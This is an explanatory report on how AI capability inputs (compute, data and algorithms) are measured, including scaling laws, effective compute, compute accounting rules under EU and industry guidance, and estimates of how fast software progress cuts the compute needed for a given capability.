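# Tracking what drives AI capability growth: compute, data, algorithms and developer reporting

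## What are the inputs to AI capability, and why track them?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program sets these numbers by running the model over examples and correcting its errors. How capable the model becomes depends mainly on three inputs: computing power ("compute"), data, and algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the methods for training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, names the same three as the drivers of progress in the most advanced systems. Tracking the inputs means estimating how much of each goes into new models and how much capability it adds, so that governments, outside testers and developers have some warning of what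 a model may be able to do.

### How developers make a model

Developers first collect data such as text, images, audio and code, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these tokens, predicting each one from those before it, while the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Runs last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The unit of this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The algorithms used in pre-training include the model's architecture and the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights. Most leading models use an architecture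 called the transformer, which gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for each prediction.

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into something people can use. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters may judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming an automatic check can often do so. Post-training data are scarcer and more expensive than web text because they include expert answers, human preferences and problems whose solutions can be checked, though developers increasingly use other models to generate some of them.

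Compute also matters when the model is in use, which engineers call inference. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning uses more compute but often solves harder problems. Developers also add software around the model that lets it search the web, run code or consult a database, which gives it new data without retraining. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during inference, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and pre-training runs.

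Developers also run many experiments to find out which data and methods work. This research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, though that spending is not visible in the finished model.

### Scaling laws

The reason for treating compute as a measurable input at all is that its effect on training is surprisingly regular. Researchers measure that effect with the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text, so that lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the resources spent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the basic form:

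L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as compute increases, and A and α are constants estimated from experiments. Because α is small, multiplying compute by a large factor reduces the loss only slightly.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls slowly as compute grows, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.05 and no minimum loss. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, provided that model size and data were well matched to the budget. People in the field talk about compute in multiples because an extra 10²⁴ FLOP that would greatly improve a small model would make almost no difference to a large one.

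The balance between model size and training data is itself an input to capability. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer can use a fixed compute budget to train a bigger model or to train on more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that, with ten times the compute, developers make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget. They attributed part of the disagreement to a training setting that the earlier team had held fixed for every run, which made shorter runs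 look worse than they were.

They then tested the claim by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, an improvement that compute figures alone would not have shown.

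Scaling laws have limits that affect everything built on them. They are fitted to past training runs, and Bengio and colleagues warn that they may fail at scales beyond current experience. They also predict loss, and a particular skill can change abruptly even while loss falls smoothly. For example, models went suddenly from poor to good at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step.

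### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Improvements in method, such as Chinchilla's, can be expressed in the same units as increases in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to improve performance as much as the new technique does. A technique that helps as much as tripling training compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

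The same idea applies over time. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, Anson Ho defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Many writers call this "algorithmic progress", though it also includes gains from better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from software, which gives the compute a developer would have needed with the older methods.

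Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later it trains a successor with 4 times as much compute and software that is 3 times as efficient. The new run uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times that of the first run, so it should perform like a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the previous year's methods. Because capability tends to follow the logarithm of compute, about 56 per cent of the improvement comes from the additional compute and 44 per cent from the software.

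The multiplication assumes that the software gain is the same at every scale. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the old and new methods must form parallel lines, with the new one shifted to the left. If the lines diverge, a gain of 3 measured on small models might be 5 on the largest, and the product would be 20 instead of 12. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that gains differ across scales.

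Anyone who applies a single industry-wide gain to a particular model also assumes that every developer has the same software at the same date. Ho, who made this assumption in earlier research, now calls it clearly false, since some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. An evaluator who credits every developer with the average gain will overestimate a lagging developer's model and underestimate a leader's. Effective compute is a usable approximation for comparing one developer's successive models of similar size, but comparisons across companies need much more care.

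It also needs a definition of "a given capability". A common choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and fitted it to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their statistical method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model scores about 50 per cent on a benchmark when the two are equal, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the difficulty. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both.

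*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, explains that the published index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running collection of its findings. A single number hides differences in particular areas, such as software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167 and Astra scored 164.

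*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on Epoch's data for a slope that works out to about 15 index points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that slope, the twelvefold increase in the example would add about 16 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. This comparison only illustrates the size of the gain, since OpenAI may have used quite different amounts of compute and software to reach that gap.

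### How fast the inputs are growing

Bengio and colleagues give three headline rates:

| Input | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the most compute-intensive models | 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2 to 6 times |
| Size of training datasets | 2.5 times |

The compute figure is considerably more reliable than the others because it describes a physical quantity that researchers can estimate from chips and running time. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a similar growth rate, 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, but they warn that data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce.

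Efficiency is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from what models achieve with the compute they are thought to have used. The range of 2 to 6 closely matches the results of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Later estimates vary even more.

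The dataset growth rate is given without a range, but that doesn't mean it is precise. It counts data points without measuring their quality, and a smaller, better-chosen dataset can be more useful than a larger one. Multiplying this rate into effective compute as a third factor would be double counting, because processing more tokens already shows up as more training compute and better data already count as software progress.

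Multiplying the other two rates together gives growth in effective compute of 10 to 30 times a year, which compounds to between 1,000 and 27,000 times over three years. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about how fast software improves.

### Why benchmark scores are not enough

Testing models is indispensable, but it can't replace tracking inputs, because scores arrive only once a model has been trained. By then the developer has already spent the money and may be using the model internally. Most benchmarks also saturate within years or even months, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues gives examples from both ends of the scale. GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1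 and o3 would probably both score close to the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The ECI eases this problem by combining tests, but it still needs a steady supply of new ones.

A score also doesn't show what caused it. A ten-point rise could come from a larger training run, better data, longer reasoning at the time of use, or training aimed at the test. Each cause has different implications for what happens next. Gains from compute will continue only while spending does, whereas a new method may spread to competitors who couldn't have afforded the larger run.

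### Four uses for input tracking

The most immediate use of tracking these inputs is deciding when a model needs new tests. Thorough evaluation for dangerous capabilities takes time, so an evaluator cannot repeat it for every minor update. A rule might require new tests whenever effective compute has risen fourfold since the last full evaluation. A rule based on raw training compute would be simpler but would miss important cases. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, though it probably took less compute to train.

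Forecasting is another reason to track inputs. Extrapolating from past scores works as long as whatever drives the trend stays the same. When Ho and colleagues projected the trend as it stood in September 2024, they slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models had just arrived. A forecaster who knows the inputs can ask whether each can keep growing. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation, and chip factories take three to five years to build. Forecasters can see such limits well before they slow progress and show up in benchmark scores.

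Tracking these inputs is also useful to lawmakers, because some laws place duties only on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But as software improves, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If software progress triples training efficiency each year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match one that needed 27 times as much compute with the original methods. To keep the threshold tied to capability, lawmakers need to know roughly how fast software is improving.

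The most ambitious use of tracking inputs is to notice an acceleration in AI progress before benchmarks show it. The concern is that AI systems may speed up the research that produces their successors. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly benchmark scores alone would reveal an acceleration, using simulated data in which capability growth suddenly doubled. Under moderate noise, their method detected the change two to three months after it began, but it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration. On real data, it placed a break in April 2024, after which frontier capability grew 1.95 times as fast, just under the twofold threshold they had set. With that rate of false alarms, the method can prompt an investigation but can hardly settle whether progress has accelerated, so investigators would also want evidence from the inputs.

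How much earlier the inputs would give warning depends on which one is growing. A surge in compute is visible in data centres and chip orders long before the resulting models exist, but outsiders have no such early sign of a surge in software efficiency. They estimate efficiency from a model's training compute, release date and benchmark results, so their estimates have the same delays and faults as the benchmarks. Developers can measure efficiency gains sooner, by comparing old and new methods in small training runs before committing to a large one. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside these companies among the biggest unknowns in judging whether AI progress is accelerating.

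## How is training compute measured, and what does the figure leave out?

Estimates of software efficiency depend on a figure for training compute. If an outsider estimates that a run used twice as much compute as it did, the developer's methods will look half as efficient as they are. The developer can calculate the figure from its own records, while outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence. Both have to decide which computations to count.

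### Calculating the figure from a developer's records

One method counts the arithmetic. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) on the forward pass, in which it makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many. This is where the factor of six in the usual formula comes from:

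C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reach. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent. The chips lose the rest mostly to moving data through memory and to waiting for earlier calculations to finish.

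Meta published enough about its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B that both methods can be applied to it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes the model as "dense", meaning it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, puts the training set at 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula therefore gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

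For the hardware method, the model card reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reports 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) made for AI work. GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, so this equals 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, lists a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At that speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta put utilisation at about 40 per cent during the main phase of pre-training, which reduces the total to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

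The hardware figure is about 16 per cent higher. Some of the gap arises because the first formula ignores the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. A detailed count that includes this computation comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues. An average utilisation of 37 per cent instead of 40 would explain the rest.

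Other models show larger gaps. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. A large discrepancy would also be a reason to look for mistakes. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only some of their parameters for each token, so entering the total number of parameters in the first formula overstates the compute. The typical mistake with the hardware formula is choosing the wrong peak speed, since an H100 is twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

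A developer can apply the first method before training begins and can use it to separate one stage of training from another. The second method covers everything the chips did, whatever the training technique, and doesn't require the developer to disclose the model's architecture or dataset size.

### Estimating it from outside

When a developer publishes none of this, outsiders have to infer the terms of the hardware formula. They can estimate the maximum number of chips from purchase records or from a data centre's power capacity. Analysts can sometimes find that capacity in permits or infer it from satellite images of the centre's cooling equipment and electrical substations. A series of images can also show roughly when a building came into use.

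Meta's run illustrates how closely an outsider could estimate training compute from power use. According to Erben and colleagues, the run used 16,384 H100s. Each draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone needed about 11.5 megawatts. Suppose that servers, networking and cooling doubled this to 23 megawatts. An outsider who knew only that total, the type of chip and the usual overhead could estimate roughly how many chips there were, but would have to guess the running time and utilisation. Leading training runs usually last two to four months. Combining that range with utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixfold spread. The figures calculated from Meta's own numbers lie near the middle of it.

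This is a favourable case, because it assumes that one site trained one model and did nothing else meanwhile. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to use several. An analyst watching only one of those clusters would have underestimated the run's compute.

Compute can also be estimated from spending. Dividing the cost of a run by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the price used. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million. An outsider who knew that cost but assumed a price of $3 would underestimate the compute by a third. Company filings are harder to use because they generally report capital spending for the whole business, including chips that serve customers.

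Estimates of research spending based on leaked figures still depend on accounting assumptions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) starts from press reports that OpenAI's 2024 costs included $3 billion for compute to train models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", apparently one year's share of the cost of chips written off over several years. Epoch assumed a two-year write-off, so it doubled the second figure and estimated a total of about $5 billion. A four-year write-off would have made the total $7 billion.

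The price of using a model is a clue to its size. Lockwood notes that OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o and thinks this probably reflects a larger model. But prices also include a profit margin, and a model's size doesn't indicate how many tokens it was trained on.

Erben and colleagues cite earlier work by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues in which estimates from the arithmetic and hardware methods differed by no more than a factor of two, even when the analysts had to guess some inputs. This agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but both estimates can be wrong if they rest on the same guess. Estimates for closed models are more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's o3 with and without tools but labels the compute figures speculative. Estimates this rough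 can separate models whose training compute differs tenfold, but they can't reliably rank two models whose compute differs by half.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A good estimate of training compute can still mislead readers about a developer's progress. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

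Epoch's explanation begins with post-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. They then found ways to train models to reason at length, which made additional post-training improve performance far more. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using the new methods could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one that previously needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

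This explains how OpenAI could manage with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran short of time. Scaling up post-training takes specially prepared data and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So, in Epoch's view, OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled its post-training as far as it could before release. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much that influenced the decision.

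OpenAI hadn't said any of this, and Epoch was inferring the company's motives from outside, but Epoch's account fits the other evidence. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. An observer who followed only the final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back.

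### What belongs in the total?

The GPT-5 comparison covers only final training runs. A broader definition could reverse the ranking, and three sets of guidance differ on which compute to count. The first is the 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies. The second, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the Commission's interpretation of the EU's AI Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The third, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), sets out seven principles meant to make the figure harder to manipulate.

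Sources differ on which compute to count. The Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Casper and colleagues would count all compute the developer used to produce the finished system, except for resources that were already free to everyone and work done purely to reduce risks to society. The Frontier Model Forum deals mainly with compute used to train the model itself.

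In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". The student gains some of the teacher's ability, but its own training run may be small. Casper and colleagues regard this as the most important loophole in compute accounting. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model used to help train it.

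Casper and colleagues describe the Commission's draft, the only version published when they wrote, as counting the compute used to train teacher models. The final text lets developers leave that compute out. One reason to do so, according to Erben and colleagues, is that nobody knows how to convert a teacher's training compute into a share of the student's capability. This is a fair objection to treating the combined compute of teacher and student as a measure of capability. It is a weaker reason to leave the teacher's compute out of the record altogether, since a developer that trained its own teacher knows exactly how much compute it used.

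**Synthetic data.** Generating text with a model for use in training also takes compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic text for phi-4, a Microsoft model known for its heavy use of such text, took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The Commission counts this compute if the data are private, including compute spent on discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Publicly available synthetic data are exempt because developers may be unable to tell them apart from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude any synthetic data that could just as easily train another model, though they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation as something to include. Epoch's own estimates cover only pre-training and post-training and leave out synthetic data generation. This alone should create a gap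 between Epoch's figures and those that developers calculate under EU rules.

Developers often train several versions, or branches, of a model and abandon most of them. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out the compute used on abandoned branches because the final model doesn't directly contain anything learned from them. The Commission similarly exempts compute that helps only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. But if the developer merges a branch's weights into the final model, the compute used to train them counts.

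Casper and colleagues object that excluding abandoned branches lets developers hide a substantial part of a project. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the amounts can be large. But experiments often inform several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that assigning basic research to any one model will always involve some judgement.

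**Recomputation.** To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, a third more. Both the Forum and the Commission exclude these extra operations because they don't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues would include them because they want to count all the operations the hardware performed. Excluding them seems better for tracking capability, since two runs that differ only in how they manage memory produce equally capable models.

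In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program then updates the weights. The six-operations formula covers only the last step, which may use the least compute. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, is an extreme example. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. They would count both, because the moves were useful only for training that system. The Commission's general rule also seems to cover a model's attempts, but it exempts the training of reward models, which are separate models that score the outputs.

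Some kinds of post-training use too little compute to matter. Tuning the Allen Institute for AI's 405-billion-parameter Tülu model to human preferences took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. But Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would soon make up most of the total, and how a model's attempts are counted would change the figure considerably.

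### One project under three rules

Suppose a developer wants a capable model that is cheap to run. It trains a teacher model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 4 trillion tokens of private text, and the developer keeps the better half. The developer then trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the 2 trillion it kept from the teacher. To save memory, it recomputes the whole forward pass during the student's training. For reinforcement learning, the student generates 3 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 1 trillion of them. The developer also trains a reward model and abandons several branches.

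The table shows the compute counted for the student under each set of rules, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The amounts for the reward model and the branches are assumptions. The others are calculated from six operations per parameter per token for training and two for generating text or repeating the forward pass. The Forum's brief doesn't discuss teachers, synthetic data or reward models, so its column follows Casper and colleagues, who read the brief as covering only the training of the model itself. All three columns include the student's attempts.

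| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Generating the teacher's text | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Training the reward model | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Recomputation | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Discarded branches | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| **Total** | **7.2** | **11.2** | **46.5** |

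The highest total is more than six times the lowest, though all three describe the same model. The differences could also have legal consequences, because the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10 in the table's units. The student is above that threshold under the Commission's rule and below it under the Forum's. If the Commission counted only the half of the teacher's text that the developer kept, the student's total would be 9.2, which is also below the threshold.

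The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent, so if a developer reports 11.2, the true figure could be anywhere between about 7.8 and 14.6.

The teacher accounts for most of the largest total, but whether its training counts depends on who made it. If the developer had used another company's freely available model, Casper and colleagues would exempt the teacher's training and the total would fall to 16.5, though the student might be just as capable. If the same teacher had five students, each student's total would include the full 30 units, and adding the five totals would count the teacher five times. This doesn't matter when a regulator checks each model against a threshold, but it would badly distort an estimate of how much compute the developer had used in a year.

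The choice of rule also affects estimates of software progress. If an analyst used the total of 7.2 to compare the student with an equally capable older model that had no teacher, the student would appear to have needed very little compute. The analyst would attribute this to better methods, even though much of the apparent reduction came from the 30 units used to train the teacher.

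## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, a developer could match it after two years of threefold annual gains with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $1.6 million on H100s at $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation. With sixtyfold annual gains, it would take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost less than $4,000. A government that monitors large clusters would have little chance of noticing a $4,000 training run, though it might notice a $1.6 million one.

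Researchers use two main methods to turn data on released models into a rate.

### Following the least compute that reaches a score

One method is to fix a score and track the least compute with which anyone has reached it. Suppose the score is 50 on some test, and an analyst has data on five invented models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 8 | 52 |
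| B | July 2024 | 12 | 61 |
| C | January 2025 | 2 | 51 |
| D | July 2025 | 1 | 47 |
| E | January 2026 | 0.5 | 55 |

Model A sets the first record. The analyst drops B, which used more compute than A, and D, which scored below 50. That leaves A, C and E. The analyst plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and draws the best-fitting line, which shows compute falling fourfold a year. With only three points, an error in one figure can change this rate a lot. If E used twice as much compute as the analyst thought, the rate would be 2.8-fold a year.

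In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks, and repeated the procedure at thresholds from 5 to 65 points. Twelve thresholds gave a slope, and the estimated fall in the compute needed ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. An average weighted by Scher's judgement of which thresholds were most trustworthy was about 60× a year.

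Scher calls this "catch-up" progress, or how quickly other developers can reproduce a leader's results with less compute. These developers know that the goal is attainable, and they can often train on the leader's outputs. Leaders may gain more slowly from better software.

The estimated rate can vary enormously with the capability threshold chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute image-recognition models needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a roughly threefold reduction per year. For 88 per cent accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a roughly 250,000-fold reduction per year.

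Two models released close together can produce an even more absurd rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month compounds to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year. More plausibly, OpenAI had more efficient methods than xAI, and the calculation treated a gap between two companies as a change over time. If the models had been released a year apart, the same figures would have given a fivefold fall per year.

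Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suspected that models of this kind, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were driving Scher's results. Many people think both models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overestimated catch-up progress, but he agreed that 3 times a year was too low. The two made similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. Scher expected a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, and Shah expected a 13-fold fall.

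### Fitting capability to compute and date

The alternative is to fit a formula to many models and treat software progress as whatever compute can't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that additional labour and capital don't account for. In their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues used a simple version:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

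Here k is how much capability rises for a given proportional increase in training compute, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family at different sizes but with the same recipe, so differences in compute should explain the differences in capability within a family. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and measured how fast it rose among the leading models. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

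The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20. Llama 3.1 has a lower k, so less of the overall rise in capability is attributed to additional compute and more to software. Ho and colleagues couldn't say why that family differed.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the same logic to time horizon, a measure of capability used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, which means it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizon rose roughly in proportion to compute to the power of 0.45. At that rate, effective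 compute must grow about 14 times a year for time horizon to grow 3.3 times. If training compute itself grew 4 times a year, software would have to supply the remaining factor of 3.4. The paper's own calculation, which matched METR's results with compute estimates for individual models, gave 3.5.

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, the source of the figure of about 3 times a year, fitted the loss instead of benchmark scores. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out its equation, which in this report's notation is:

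L = L∞ + A · e^(−gt) / P^α + B · e^(−ht) / D^β

P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years since a starting date. The two exponential terms reduce the loss each year for a model of unchanged size and data, at rates set by the constants g and h. α and β measure how much the loss falls as parameters and data increase. Software makes data more productive at a rate of h/β.

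In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed these estimates and added his own best guess:

| Source | Method | Models | Fall in compute needed (times per year) | Interval | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Fit of loss to model size, data and date | 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) | Pre-training only |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Fit of time horizon to compute and date | 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) | Mostly pre-training |
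| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Fit of combined benchmark scores to compute and date | To 2025 | 6 | 1–50 (range across three families) | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher (2025) | Least compute reaching a score | 2023–2025 | 16 (median) | 2–200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho (2026) | Judgement from all the evidence | – | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | All training |

Ho's essay rounds two of the entries differently, giving 3 (2–40) for Whitfill and colleagues and a lower limit of 2 for the 2025 benchmark study. Epoch AI recalculated the interval for the 2024 study with updated data, which made it much wider than in the original paper. "Mostly pre-training" means the capability measure includes some gains from post-training, but the compute figures rarely include the compute developers used for it.

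Ho stresses that the evidence is weak, but he thinks a fall of "several times a year" is probably right because different methods broadly agree. Three of the studies rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, however, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. A separate comparison gives some support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Based on how MMLU scores rise with compute in other GPT models, that gap implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

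### Why the estimates disagree

The data are poor, but part of the disagreement between estimates may be real. A study of pre-training up to 2023 misses the gains from reasoning models, so later estimates that capture some of them should be higher.

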